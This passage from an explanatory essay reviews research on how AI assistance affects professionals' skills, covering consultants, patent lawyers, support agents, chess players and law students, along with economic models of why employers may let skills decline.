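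The missing half of the participants could also have distorted the comparison. If weaker consultants gave up more often when they had no ChatGPT, the controls who remained would have been stronger than the AI users from the start. That would make the AI users look worse on the technical questions than they should. The first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues had a similar problem.

### Using ChatGPT to check ChatGPT

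The statistics task is unusual because half the consultants used ChatGPT to check work that ChatGPT had produced. They scored 20 points higher on average than those without it, even though a tool might repeat its own mistakes when asked to find them. For people who know little statistics, asking the tool about its own output therefore seems to have been better than working from public sources. The trial does not show how well either group would have found errors in a subject they knew.

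BCG suggests that the AI users could spot obvious errors in ChatGPT's code because they were familiar with merging and cleaning data, even though they had never coded in Python. For example, a consultant who merges two lists of 1,000 customers and gets 40,000 rows can tell that something has gone wrong without reading the code.

They had less information to work from in the prediction task, where BCG reports that the AI users were more likely than the controls to be misled by the AI. Since the controls had no AI to mislead them, this presumably means that the AI users more often reached a particular wrong conclusion. The AI users still scored higher overall, partly because ChatGPT suggested techniques they would not have thought of.

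Wiles and colleagues also asked people before and after the tasks to predict which problems ChatGPT could solve. Afterwards, the AI users made worse predictions than the controls and were more overconfident in the tool, although they had just used it on problems chosen because it could not solve them alone. They may have judged it by how much it had helped them, without accounting for the errors they had missed. Users who do not know a tool's weaknesses do not know where to check its work, so this kind of overconfidence could reduce error detection even if their own skill stays the same.

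### Patent lawyers over three months

An afternoon is too short to show what regular use of AI does to a professional's skill. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms for three months. David Autor is an economist at MIT, and his six co-authors work at Google.

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent will protect. A main claim might cover a cup with a hinged lid, and a dependent claim might add that the lid has a spout. If the claims are too narrow, a rival can make a small change and copy the rest, but a court may invalidate claims that are too broad. Lawyers usually need years of practice under a senior colleague to draft claims well, and other patent lawyers can grade a draft without knowing who wrote it.

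Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean, describes how the trial worked. The researchers randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, and 43 to go without it until the trial ended. InFlow could rewrite a selected sentence, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert might, and check for inconsistencies. The control group kept using their usual legal software.

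| When | Task | Who could use AI | AI group: completed, of 90 | Controls: completed, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Draft claims and a description | AI group only | 70 | 35 |
| Day 90 | The same for a harder invention | AI group only | 67 | 31 |
| Day 90 | Correct a flawed draft | Nobody | 62 | 29 |

For the drafting tasks, the lawyers worked from an inventor's notes and drawings of a made-up invention. Two lawyers from a separate firm graded each piece of work without knowing whether its author had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on whether a court would enforce the patent, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means wording the claims as broadly and flexibly as the patent office's rules allow. The researchers expressed the scores in standard deviations of the control group's scores.

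Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 SD higher than the controls' drafts after 10 days and 0.38 SD higher after 90. According to Park, Google describes the 0.34 SD gain as a rise of about 10 percentile points, so a typical lawyer would overtake about 10 of every 100 colleagues working without AI. The difference between 0.34 and 0.38 is too small to suggest that the lawyers got better at using the tool, especially as the later task was harder and fewer people completed it.

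Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most. A firm judging its staff by these drafts would have thought its junior lawyers were catching up with its senior ones.

Drafts may become even weaker evidence of a lawyer's ability as the tools improve. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. If a tool can write a better draft than most lawyers, a good draft does little to show that the lawyer who submits it could have written it or could find its errors.

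### Correcting a flawed draft without AI

Autor and colleagues tested the lawyers' own judgement with redlining (marking corrections and comments on a draft). They used AI to produce a patent application with many errors of substance and style. Working without AI, every lawyer had to correct its title, field, background, summary and claims, and write five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

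Park gives examples of what such a reviewer looks for. Patent lawyers call some mistakes "patent profanity", such as using the words "must" and "essential" in ways that needlessly narrow the protection. If an application calls a steel handle "essential", a rival may be able to avoid the patent by using a plastic one. A reviewer who checks only for clear and correct English will leave the word in, because the sentence reads well.

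This test is closer to supervising AI than the school experiments were. The lawyers had to find and fix the faults in an AI-generated draft using only their own knowledge, as a firm expects them to do before it files a real one. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that under the US patent office's 2024 guidance, lawyers who use AI must still check that what they submit is accurate.

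Like Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions, redlining cannot show whether people would look for errors unprompted. It also measures error detection only indirectly, because the graders marked the overall quality of the work. A lawyer who missed a serious fault could make up some of the lost marks by improving the rest.

Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers in the AI group scored no higher on average than junior controls, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them had strong scores and more had weak scores.

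The junior controls were still doing patent work during the three months and presumably improving at it, so the juniors with AI may also have improved, by about as much as they would have without it. The trial found no average harm from the tool, but the lawyers whose drafts AI had improved most showed no matching improvement in judgement.

Autor told Lichtenberg (2026) that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (*The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*). AI narrowed the gap between junior and senior lawyers in drafting but seemed to widen it when they reviewed work without AI.

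### How much weight 24 junior lawyers can bear

The striking difference between junior and senior lawyers is based on very few people. Park reports that 24 juniors took the redlining test, 7 of them controls. That leaves 67 seniors, 22 of them controls.

A short formula gives a rough idea of how much chance could have affected the results. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is:

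margin = 1.96 × √(1 ÷ number with AI + 1 ÷ number of controls)

| Lawyers | With AI | Controls | AI group's lead | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more years' experience | 45 | 22 | 0.45 SD | ± 0.5 SD |
| Less than seven years | 17 | 7 | about zero | ± 0.9 SD |
| Everyone | 62 | 29 | about 0.3 SD | ± 0.4 SD |

The overall lead in the last row is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of lawyers. In this simple calculation, even the seniors' gain could be due to chance, and the juniors might have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. The margin of error on the difference between seniors and juniors is about one standard deviation, more than twice the difference itself. Comparing lawyers within the same firm, which the design allows, could make the estimates more precise.

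The evidence for a split in the juniors' scores is even weaker, because it compares the spread of 17 people's scores with the spread of 7 people's. A trial with two AI users for every control would need about 175 juniors, more than all the lawyers in this trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.45 SD among them.

A starting score for each lawyer would have helped. Under the trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), up to 350 lawyers would redline drafts shortly after joining and again three months later, but in the trial they redlined only at the end. Random assignment should make the groups equally skilled at the start on average, but with seven people, one or two unusually good reviewers could make the controls look strong. The registration also distinguished junior from expert lawyers without specifying years of experience.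 Park reports that the seven-year line is a convention in the profession, which the researchers adopted on the advice of Google's lawyers, but moving it by a year or two could change the results for such a small group.

Dropouts are a smaller worry. Ninety-one of the 133 lawyers completed all the tasks. Judging by the numbers in each group, 31% of the AI users and 33% of the controls did not do the redlining, so the tool does not seem to have affected how many dropped out. The two groups could still have lost different kinds of lawyers.

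The graders often disagreed, and the two marks for the same work correlated at 0.47 to 0.59. Such disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, but it is unlikely to have created a false one because the graders did not know who had used AI.

### Other reasons the senior lawyers might have done better

The time limit may have helped the AI group. On day 90, the lawyers had four hours for drafting and redlining together. If InFlow made drafting quicker, its users could have spent longer on the redlining or started it less tired. The juniors should have had the same advantage, though, and it did not raise their average. The registration included a plan to ask lawyers how long they spent on each task, and their answers would help to show whether the shared time limit mattered.

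The AI group also got more teaching. Both groups were offered optional material on AI and on writing prompts, but only the AI group received guidance on InFlow and a library of prompts for patent drafting. A prompt to write claims without needlessly limiting words also reminds the reader to look for such words, so an experienced lawyer might have learned something from reading the prompts even if she never ran them.

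It is also unclear how strictly anyone could enforce the ban on AI. Under the registered plan, lawyers could do the tasks whenever they chose within a week. Such work is hard to supervise, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilot studies. Cheating by lawyers who had grown used to the tool would raise the AI group's scores, but there is no particular reason to think seniors cheated more than juniors.

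Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the study and paid its direct costs, and that MIT's ethics committee decided that MIT was not engaged in the research. Google's representatives called it independent research that Autor did as part of a fellowship at Google. The participating firms all draft patents for Google, so their lawyers may have wanted its tool to look good. An outside firm graded the work blind, which limits how much that could have influenced the scores. Google also publicized the juniors' results, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted only good news about its product.

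More fundamentally, nobody tested the AI group's drafting without AI. The redlining test measured how well the lawyers could correct a draft. After three months with InFlow, a senior lawyer might have become better at correcting drafts but worse at writing them from scratch, and the test would have shown only the improvement.

### What someone has to know already

Together, the two trials suggest that what people learn from an AI tool depends on what they knew beforehand.

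| Skill at the start | People | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly absent | Consultants doing data science | 17 to 49 points ahead of controls | No sign of a lead |
| Half-built | Lawyers with less than seven years' experience | Ahead of controls, and gained more than seniors | No average lead, more high and low scores |
| Established | Lawyers with seven or more years' experience | Ahead of controls, but gained less than juniors | 0.45 SD ahead |

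A plausible reason for this pattern is that an experienced lawyer can compare the tool's proposed claim with the one she would have written. She practises finding faults when the tool's version is worse, and when it is better, she can see why and may use the idea again. A beginner with no version of her own can only accept or reject a fluent sentence. Autor makes much the same argument to Lichtenberg, saying that the lawyers who improved were those who already had "foundational mental models".

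On this account, a senior lawyer who uses AI every day for three months is practicing reviewing drafts, which is the skill the test measured. The same account would also explain why the tool helped the juniors' drafts most, since they had the most to gain from borrowing its sentences.

The table is weaker evidence for this idea than it looks. The consultants used ChatGPT for up to three hours, while the lawyers used InFlow for three months and took a different test, so expertise may not explain the difference between the top row and the others. The two groups of lawyers had the same tool and took the same test, but there were only 24 juniors. Autor and colleagues also describe redlining as close to the judgement that senior lawyers already exercise in their daily work. If juniors rarely do that kind of work, they may have learned things about drafting that a review task did not measure.

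Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether expertise protects people. Experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions than beginners did, and established Codeforces users showed no clear sign that AI-like practice slowed their progress. But the Polish endoscopists were also very experienced, and their detection rate without AI fell. One possible difference is that a lawyer reading an AI's draft has to judge the whole text, whereas an endoscopist can wait for the software to mark a polyp and never learn of any that both missed. If so, expertise would protect people only when their work still requires them to use it.

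Expertise also has to be in the right subject. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, even experienced programmers seem to have learned less about an unfamiliar library when they used AI. The consultants were also accomplished professionals, but in another field. Someone with twenty years in a profession may be a beginner at the part of the job that a new tool has just made possible for her.

Beginners can sometimes learn from AI too. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that, in a randomised trial, law students who used AI early in an assignment did better later without it. These students presumably knew less law than any of the lawyers. If some of the junior lawyers really did improve while others got worse, how they used the tool may have mattered as much as their experience. InFlow could either write text for a lawyer or criticise what she had written. A trial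 could test this directly by giving some juniors only the writing features and others only the criticism.

The consultants' trial could provide a further check without new participants. Consultants who could already code a little did especially well with ChatGPT. If prior knowledge decides whether people learn from the tool, these consultants should also have gained more than complete beginners on the questions they answered without ChatGPT.

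Three months of data cannot show whether junior lawyers who draft with AI will develop the expertise of today's seniors. The seniors in the trial had all started work by about 2019, before chatbots could draft a claim. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that people of that generation built their judgement by working through cases unaided, making instructive mistakes and being corrected, and that none of this was visible in the finished work. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* raises a similar concern, that AI could undermine the "productive struggle" through which professionals develop deep understanding. If that is how the seniors acquired the knowledge that let them learn from InFlow, a junior who drafts with AI from her first week may reach her seventh year without that knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to follow new lawyers for years and regularly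 test them without the tool.

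## Support agents, chess players and law students who kept what the tool taught them

Only experienced lawyers showed clear signs of having learned from AI in the patent trial, but in customer support, beginners' work improved most with AI. Support agents who had used it for a few months also seem to have worked faster even when it broke down. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat for a large software company. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version in 2025.

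Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong. The AI assistant, built on GPT-3, followed the conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and she could use, edit or ignore them. The AI's developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so it could pass some of their habits on to other agents.

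The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who did not. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Managers chose who got the assistant first, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

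### What happened when the assistant crashed

These gains were all measured while agents had the AI's help. To find out what the agents had learned, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at the AI's occasional outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. They used the supplier's reports on the worst outages to identify periods when a large share of chats had lost their suggestions. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100%.

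The researchers found that chats were about 10% to 15% shorter with the AI working than before the agents had it, and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. If the agents had only been relying on the suggestions, their chats during outages should have returned to the old length, and if their skills had atrophied, those chats should have become longer than before.

The longer agents had used the AI, the more time they saved during outages. Agents who lost the AI a month after getting it were not much faster than before they had it, but agents who lost it after three months were. When the AI was working, agents saved time as soon as they got it, and the saving then stayed fairly steady.

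Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, either copying them or typing something very similar. Those who had followed them closely in their first month soon became faster, even during outages. Those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages than before they had AI, even after months of access.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the agents learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. An agent who had never recapped a customer's problem might do so because the AI suggested it, notice that it helped, and keep doing it. Managers coached each agent only once a week, and often pointed out poor figures, such as slow chats, without explaining how to improve them.

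But the evidence is only suggestive. Learning cannot explain why agents would save more time without the AI than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that outages were "rare and not necessarily random", so the chats during them may have been different. If the AI crashed on a morning when many customers had simple password questions, agents would have seemed faster without having learned anything. The estimates are also imprecise because there were few outages.

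Some agents may still have had the AI during an outage, because a crash could cut off people who logged in after it but not those already logged in. The researchers selected periods in which many chats were affected, but not necessarily all. They also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so they could measure only speed, which doesn't show whether an agent had become better at solving problems.

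The agents who followed suggestions closely may have been quick learners who would have improved anyway. Ordinary experience is less likely to explain the whole result, because the agents who ignored the suggestions also gained experience and were no faster during outages.

Tsipursky describes the finding as a sign that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned. But the outage analysis divides agents by how closely they followed the AI, not by experience, so it cannot show whether the best agents lost any skill. These agents followed the AI more over time, even though it slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that they were accepting adequate suggestions instead of thinking of better replies, and atrophy could begin that way.

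### A machine as the opponent

Chess players have practised with computers for decades, but tournaments ban them, so tournament games test unaided skill. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where the machines were almost impossible to get until about 1989. The study covers 1970 to 2000 and uses data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Ratings in the two regions followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and their advantage disappeared once Soviet players could get the machines too.

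Access to chess computers raised a player's rating on the Elo scale, the usual one in chess, by about 11 points. The standard Elo formula shows how much that matters in a game (a draw counts as half a win):

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating lead ÷ 400))

An 11-point rating lead raises a player's expected score from 50% to 51.6%. Gaessler and Piezunka estimated a difference in the level of players' ratings, not the annual gain of roughly 11 points that Yao describes. They knew who lived where a chess computer was available, but not who used one, so the people who practised with one probably gained more than 11 points.

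Western and Soviet players' lives differed in many other ways, but several details suggest that the computers mattered. Early machines always opened the same way when they played white, so people usually practised as white. Western players' moves improved more in games they played as white, though the difference between white and black was not statistically significant. The benefit was largely limited to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time, and it was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find.

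As Yao points out, a chess computer replaces a player's opponent but not her training. She still has to study the position, predict the reply and choose a move. If she misses something, she finds out when the computer takes her bishop. She would get much less practice if the computer also chose her moves.

Players can also learn from a machine's answers if they later have to play without them. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves by professional players of the board game Go, from before and after the release of a program that had beaten the best of them. The players' moves improved and became more like the program's, especially early in the game. Early moves are the easiest to memorise, so some of this improvement may come from memory rather than better judgement.

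Players with access to chess computers became stronger overall, but Gaessler and Piezunka found that they were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. A machine may play weakly, but it does not get tired or lose concentration, so people who practise against it see fewer of the sudden mistakes that human opponents make. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest having training programs blunder occasionally to keep people alert, much like planting errors for mammogram readers.

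### Law students who started with AI

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, including Daniel Schwarcz, expected AI to weaken their students' reasoning and designed an experiment to test this. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year students into two groups. The tasks concerned an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the details of each task:

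| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo explaining the rule, based on five sources | 75 minutes | With AI | Without AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Without AI | Without AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's case, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | Without AI | Without AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | With AI | With AI |

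The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students who used it for the first memo finished sooner, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that their work was 50% to 70% better. Neither group had AI for the next tasks, but the students who had used it earlier did no worse than the others on the questions from memory and wrote better memos about the client's case.

Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that this later advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule, which they then applied better. But the students could consult their first memos while they wrote the second, so a student with a better first memo, partly written by Gemini, might have done better just because she had better notes. The questions they answered from memory are a fairer test of understanding. On those,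 the paper's abstract reports no loss but does not claim a gain. With only six questions, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

The control group may also have been short of time. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) argued that nobody could fully absorb the material and write a memo in 75 minutes. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and that the control group took about 69 minutes on average. With an average that close to the limit, many of these students probably did run short of time. Schwarcz points out that lawyers often work to tight deadlines, but the AI group's advantage might shrink if everyone had an afternoon to read.

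The researchers also told the AI group to upload the sources to Gemini, read them, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. Schwarcz accepts that a different design might have produced the harm he expected. He still bans AI in his first-year classes because nobody has data on how it affects the long-term development of legal skills.

In the revision task, students with weak second memos improved them with AI, but students with strong ones tended to make them worse. Schwarcz suspects that the stronger students were tired and short of time, and accepted small wording changes that made their arguments less precise. If so, these were commission errors, because the students had just shown they could write something better.

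Chance in the grading could explain part of this pattern. A memo that the graders had marked too generously would tend to score lower the second time, and one they had marked too harshly would tend to score higher. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was.

### Acting, seeing the result and trying again

Tsipursky suggests that people may learn from AI when they have to use its advice, see the result and then handle the next case. The support agents did this many times a week, and the chess players did it with every move. The senior patent lawyers also had to judge and revise the AI's drafts. A student who copies a chatbot's solution to a mathematics problem can skip these steps.

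The law students fit this explanation less well. They used AI for one memo, and nobody told them whether it was right before they moved on. They may have benefited from starting with a good explanation that they had to check and then apply on their own.

A tool that offers practice with feedback doesn't always teach people more than other methods. The guided mathematics tutor offered both, yet its users learned no more than students with textbooks, possibly because the students without AI were already getting useful practice. By contrast, the support agents' alternative to the tool was a brief weekly coaching session, and the chess players who gained most had few human opponents nearby. A tool may therefore teach people more when it provides instruction or practice they would otherwise lack.

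No study appears to have tested these features separately, and Tsipursky presents his explanation as a hypothesis. Some experiments come close. The Turkish school trial compared hints with answers, and Yao describes another in which students' skills improved more with a system that responded to their work than with fixed guidance. But these experiments varied the kind of help students received and did not separately vary whether they saw the results of their decisions or how often they could try again.

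A customer-support company could test the features separately by assigning each one independently to a random half of its agents. One half would write their own reply before seeing the AI's suggestion, one half would learn a week later whether each customer's problem had stayed fixed, and one half would get several similar problems in a row. To see which agents had learned the most without waiting for the system to crash, the company could then switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and check both how fast agents worked and whether they solved the problems.

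## Why employers may let skills decline, and when that is reasonable

A support company that switched its AI off on random days would learn what its agents could do alone, but they would probably work more slowly on those days. Regular practice without a tool also takes time, and keeping the skill is not always worth that time to an employer.

### Skills that can safely go

Few offices pay anyone to practise long division. Calculators are cheap, always within reach and almost never wrong, so an hour a week of mental arithmetic would be better spent on something else. Relying on a tool also doesn't have to damage related skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving.

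This reasoning applies to any skill that a reliable and available tool replaces at lower cost. It is weaker if the tool sometimes fails and a person has to take over, or if unfamiliar problems come up that the tool handles badly. Yao argues that losing routine skill to AI looks harmless only if the tool is always available and always works.

Someone also has to judge the output, which doesn't always take the skill needed to produce it. A person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. But checking a diagnosis or a legal argument can be nearly as hard as producing it, so the skill is worth more in those cases.

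AI is still less dependable than a calculator, so an employer has to compare the cost of keeping a skill with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

### What practice costs and what it saves

The earlier example of a reviewer with 1,000 cases can be extended to a whole department, again with invented figures. A hundred reviewers check 50,000 cases a year. Practice without the tool costs $200,000 a year and keeps their catch rate at 60%. Without it, the rate falls to 30%. The practice pays for itself if the average mistake costs the firm more than:

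cost of practice ÷ (cases × tool's error rate × gain in catch rate)

| Tool's error rate | Errors a year | Caught without practice | Caught with practice | Extra mistakes stopped | Break-even cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 750 | 1,500 | 750 | $267 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 300 | $667 |

Suppose a mistake costs the firm $500. With the first tool, practice saves $375,000 a year, well over its $200,000 cost. With the better tool, it saves only $150,000, so the firm gains $50,000 a year by cancelling practice. Clients also see fewer mistakes than before, 700 instead of 1,000.

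Practice would be as worthwhile as before if the remaining errors cost two and a half times as much, which could happen if the better tool has eliminated the trivial errors and left the serious ones. But the remaining errors may also be so subtle that even a well-practised reviewer misses them, which would make practice even less worthwhile.

Rare disasters can also make practice worth paying for. Suppose the better tool makes a $5 million mistake once in ten years, and practice raises the chance of catching it from 30% to 60%. That adds an average of $150,000 a year to the benefit of practice, for a total of $300,000, against a cost of $200,000. But in nine years out of ten, the accounts will show $200,000 spent to save $150,000. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results has good reason to cut the practice.

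All of this assumes the firm knows its catch rates. The managers of the Finnish accounting firm, for example, never tested their staff's knowledge, so they had no figures for such a calculation.

### Practice gets harder as tools get more reliable

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI works better than its employee but sometimes fails. Involving her in the work lowers output today but preserves her skill for when she has to take over. The firm involves her less if it expects the AI to fail less often in future, but just as much if it expects the AI to do better work and fail as often as before, because it needs her skill only when the AI is down. The model leaves out much of a reviewer's value, since this employee can only make the output worse while the AI is running.

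Greater reliability also makes her skill harder to maintain. In the model, the share of the work she must stay involved in to avoid getting worse is:

forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × chance that the AI fails + forgetting rate)

With the forgetting rate of 0.3 and learning rate of 0.5 that Singh and colleagues use in an example, the worker has to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The share rises because they assume that failures give people useful practice. Regular exercises could replace that practice, but the employer would have to pay for them.

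Paying people to stay alert has a similar problem. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which, as an AI grows more reliable, motivating people to watch it becomes prohibitively expensive, so a firm may prefer a less reliable AI.

### A model of learning and disuse

A firm can also choose to let skill decline while knowing exactly what it will lose. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show how, using a model of one worker. Her skill, S, is what she can produce without AI, S̄ is the most she could ever reach, and u is the share of her work that goes to the AI. Her skill changes over time like this:

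dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(S̄ − S) − κuS

The first part is what she learns from the work she still does, and the second is what she forgets because of the work she hands over. The constant κ sets the speed of both. Skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who gives half of her work to AI ends up with half of her potential skill. Her output is:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is what the tool contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. The γ term reduces the benefit of each additional task the user hands over, because users hand over the easiest ones first.

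For a simple example, let κ be 0.3 a year and set S̄, α, β and γ to 1. The worker starts at her full potential. She plans about ten years ahead, which the model represents by discounting future output at 10% a year. Her manager plans about three years ahead and discounts at 33%. Each would choose a different amount of AI:

| | Worker's choice | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to AI | 12.5% | 26% |
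| Output at first, compared with no AI | 111% | 119% |
| Time until output falls below its old level | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Skill in the long run | 87.5% | 74% |
| Output in the long run | 98% | 93% |

Even the worker's own choice eventually leaves her slightly less productive than before, but it is reasonable because the early gains are worth more to her than the later loss. Under the manager's choice, output stays above its old level for longer than he plans ahead. Over the worker's longer horizon, however, his choice leaves her slightly worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this an augmentation trap.

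The same equations describe when a skill can safely be lost. If α − γ is greater than S̄, the tool alone produces more than the worker could at her best. Giving the tool all the work then raises output permanently, even though her skill falls to zero. Caosun and Aral suggest data entry as an example.

The decline in the model depends on treating all work given to AI as lost practice. The support agents who kept working faster during outages seem to have learned from their tool, which cannot happen in this model. The model also assumes that the tool never improves, so it may predict a fall in output that better software would prevent. Caosun and Aral chose the model's values for illustration and did not estimate them from a real workplace.

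### Who bears the loss

The break-even figure of $267 applies when the firm bears the full cost of every mistake. If its clients bear 60% of the cost and can't recover it, a mistake has to cost more than $667 in total before practice saves the firm money. The clients might have been willing to pay for the practice themselves, but they can't see the reviewers' catch rate.

Staff turnover also weakens the incentive, because people who leave take their skill to another employer, who paid nothing for it. Suppose the practice brings benefits only in the following year, by which time untrained people have replaced a quarter of the reviewers. Even if the firm bears the full cost of mistakes, the break-even figure rises from $267 to $356.

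The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers would pay for training in equally useful skills everywhere by accepting lower wages while they learned. Employers would not pay for it, because competition would force them to pay a trained worker her full value, and they would never recover the cost of training her. In practice, firms do pay for some of this training. One explanation is that pay often rises more slowly than skill, so a better-trained worker earns her employer more than she costs.

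Singh and colleagues add that firms with fixed pay scales may compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. In their model, this mainly benefits workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. If workers give little thought to what a job will teach them, firms preserve less skill than they would if nobody could leave.

Some employers are aware of the problem. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. They also report that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

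### Deskilling on purpose

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers often deliberately broke jobs into simpler tasks and took the planning away from workers, in order to hire people at lower wages for each task and control the pace of work. On this view, an employer may welcome the loss of skill, because workers who can't do the whole job are easier to replace and have less bargaining power.

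Critics replied that many managers want the opposite. Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers often give skilled workers discretion, which he called "responsible autonomy", because it wins their cooperation. Others thought Braverman had underestimated how much workers resist and paid too little attention to the skilled jobs that new technology creates.

The accounting firm's managers seem to have overlooked the loss of skill rather than planned it. But Singh and colleagues' model includes a version of Braverman's motive, since a more skilled worker costs more to employ in it. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says that firms are racing to "extract the knowledge of their lawyers" and build it into AI systems, and may then need fewer lawyers. This resembles the strategy Braverman described, although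 a firm could also use such a system to teach its juniors.

### Trainees whose help is no longer needed

Skill can also fail to form when nobody wants that result. In open surgery, the surgeon needs trainees' help, and they learn by doing a growing share of the operation. A surgical robot lets the surgeon control the operation from a console, so she needs much less help. In *Shadow Learning*, Matthew Beane (2019) found that the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working when robots were used, and only a minority of trainees became competent with them. These trainees specialised early, rehearsed outside the operating theatre and took on difficult work with little supervision, often against the rules.

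A hospital has no obvious reason to object at the time when an expert operates in place of a trainee, because the expert does the operation well. The problem comes years later, when the hospital needs new experts. Yao sees a parallel in generative AI, which can deprive a learner of practice by doing the exercise for her.

Many office jobs have trained people incidentally. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, tells Axios that junior lawyers' work has always both brought in fees and trained the lawyers. Clients paid for routine document review, and the juniors learned from doing it. *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (Harker, 2026) describes this as a subsidy that AI has cut. Once software reviews the documents more cheaply, the firm has to pay for training directly, and a rival can save money by hiring the people the firm has trained.

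Young people's employment has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records to compare these jobs with less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, a gap that had grown from 15% a year earlier. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) notes that experienced workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap, and that the decline is concentrated where AI automates work.

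The cause is less certain. The underlying paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reports that the pattern weakens after accounting for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the evidence is descriptive rather than causal. According to Catrinescu, the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD considers language models' role limited. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that economists are unsure whether AI explains graduates' difficulties.

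Other figures on entry-level hiring are mixed. Entry-level postings on the job site Indeed fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior postings rose 14.7%, but US employers in a spring survey planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates.

Hiring fewer juniors may be reasonable if firms will need fewer seniors. Catrinescu modelled the case where firms still need seniors and found that a typical firm would run short of them in 2032. The resulting loss of output would reach 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on how fast AI takes over expert work, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that people become experts only by practising what the AI can't do. If training with AI works as well as the support agents' results suggest, the shortage could be much smaller.

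### When everyone stops adding to shared knowledge

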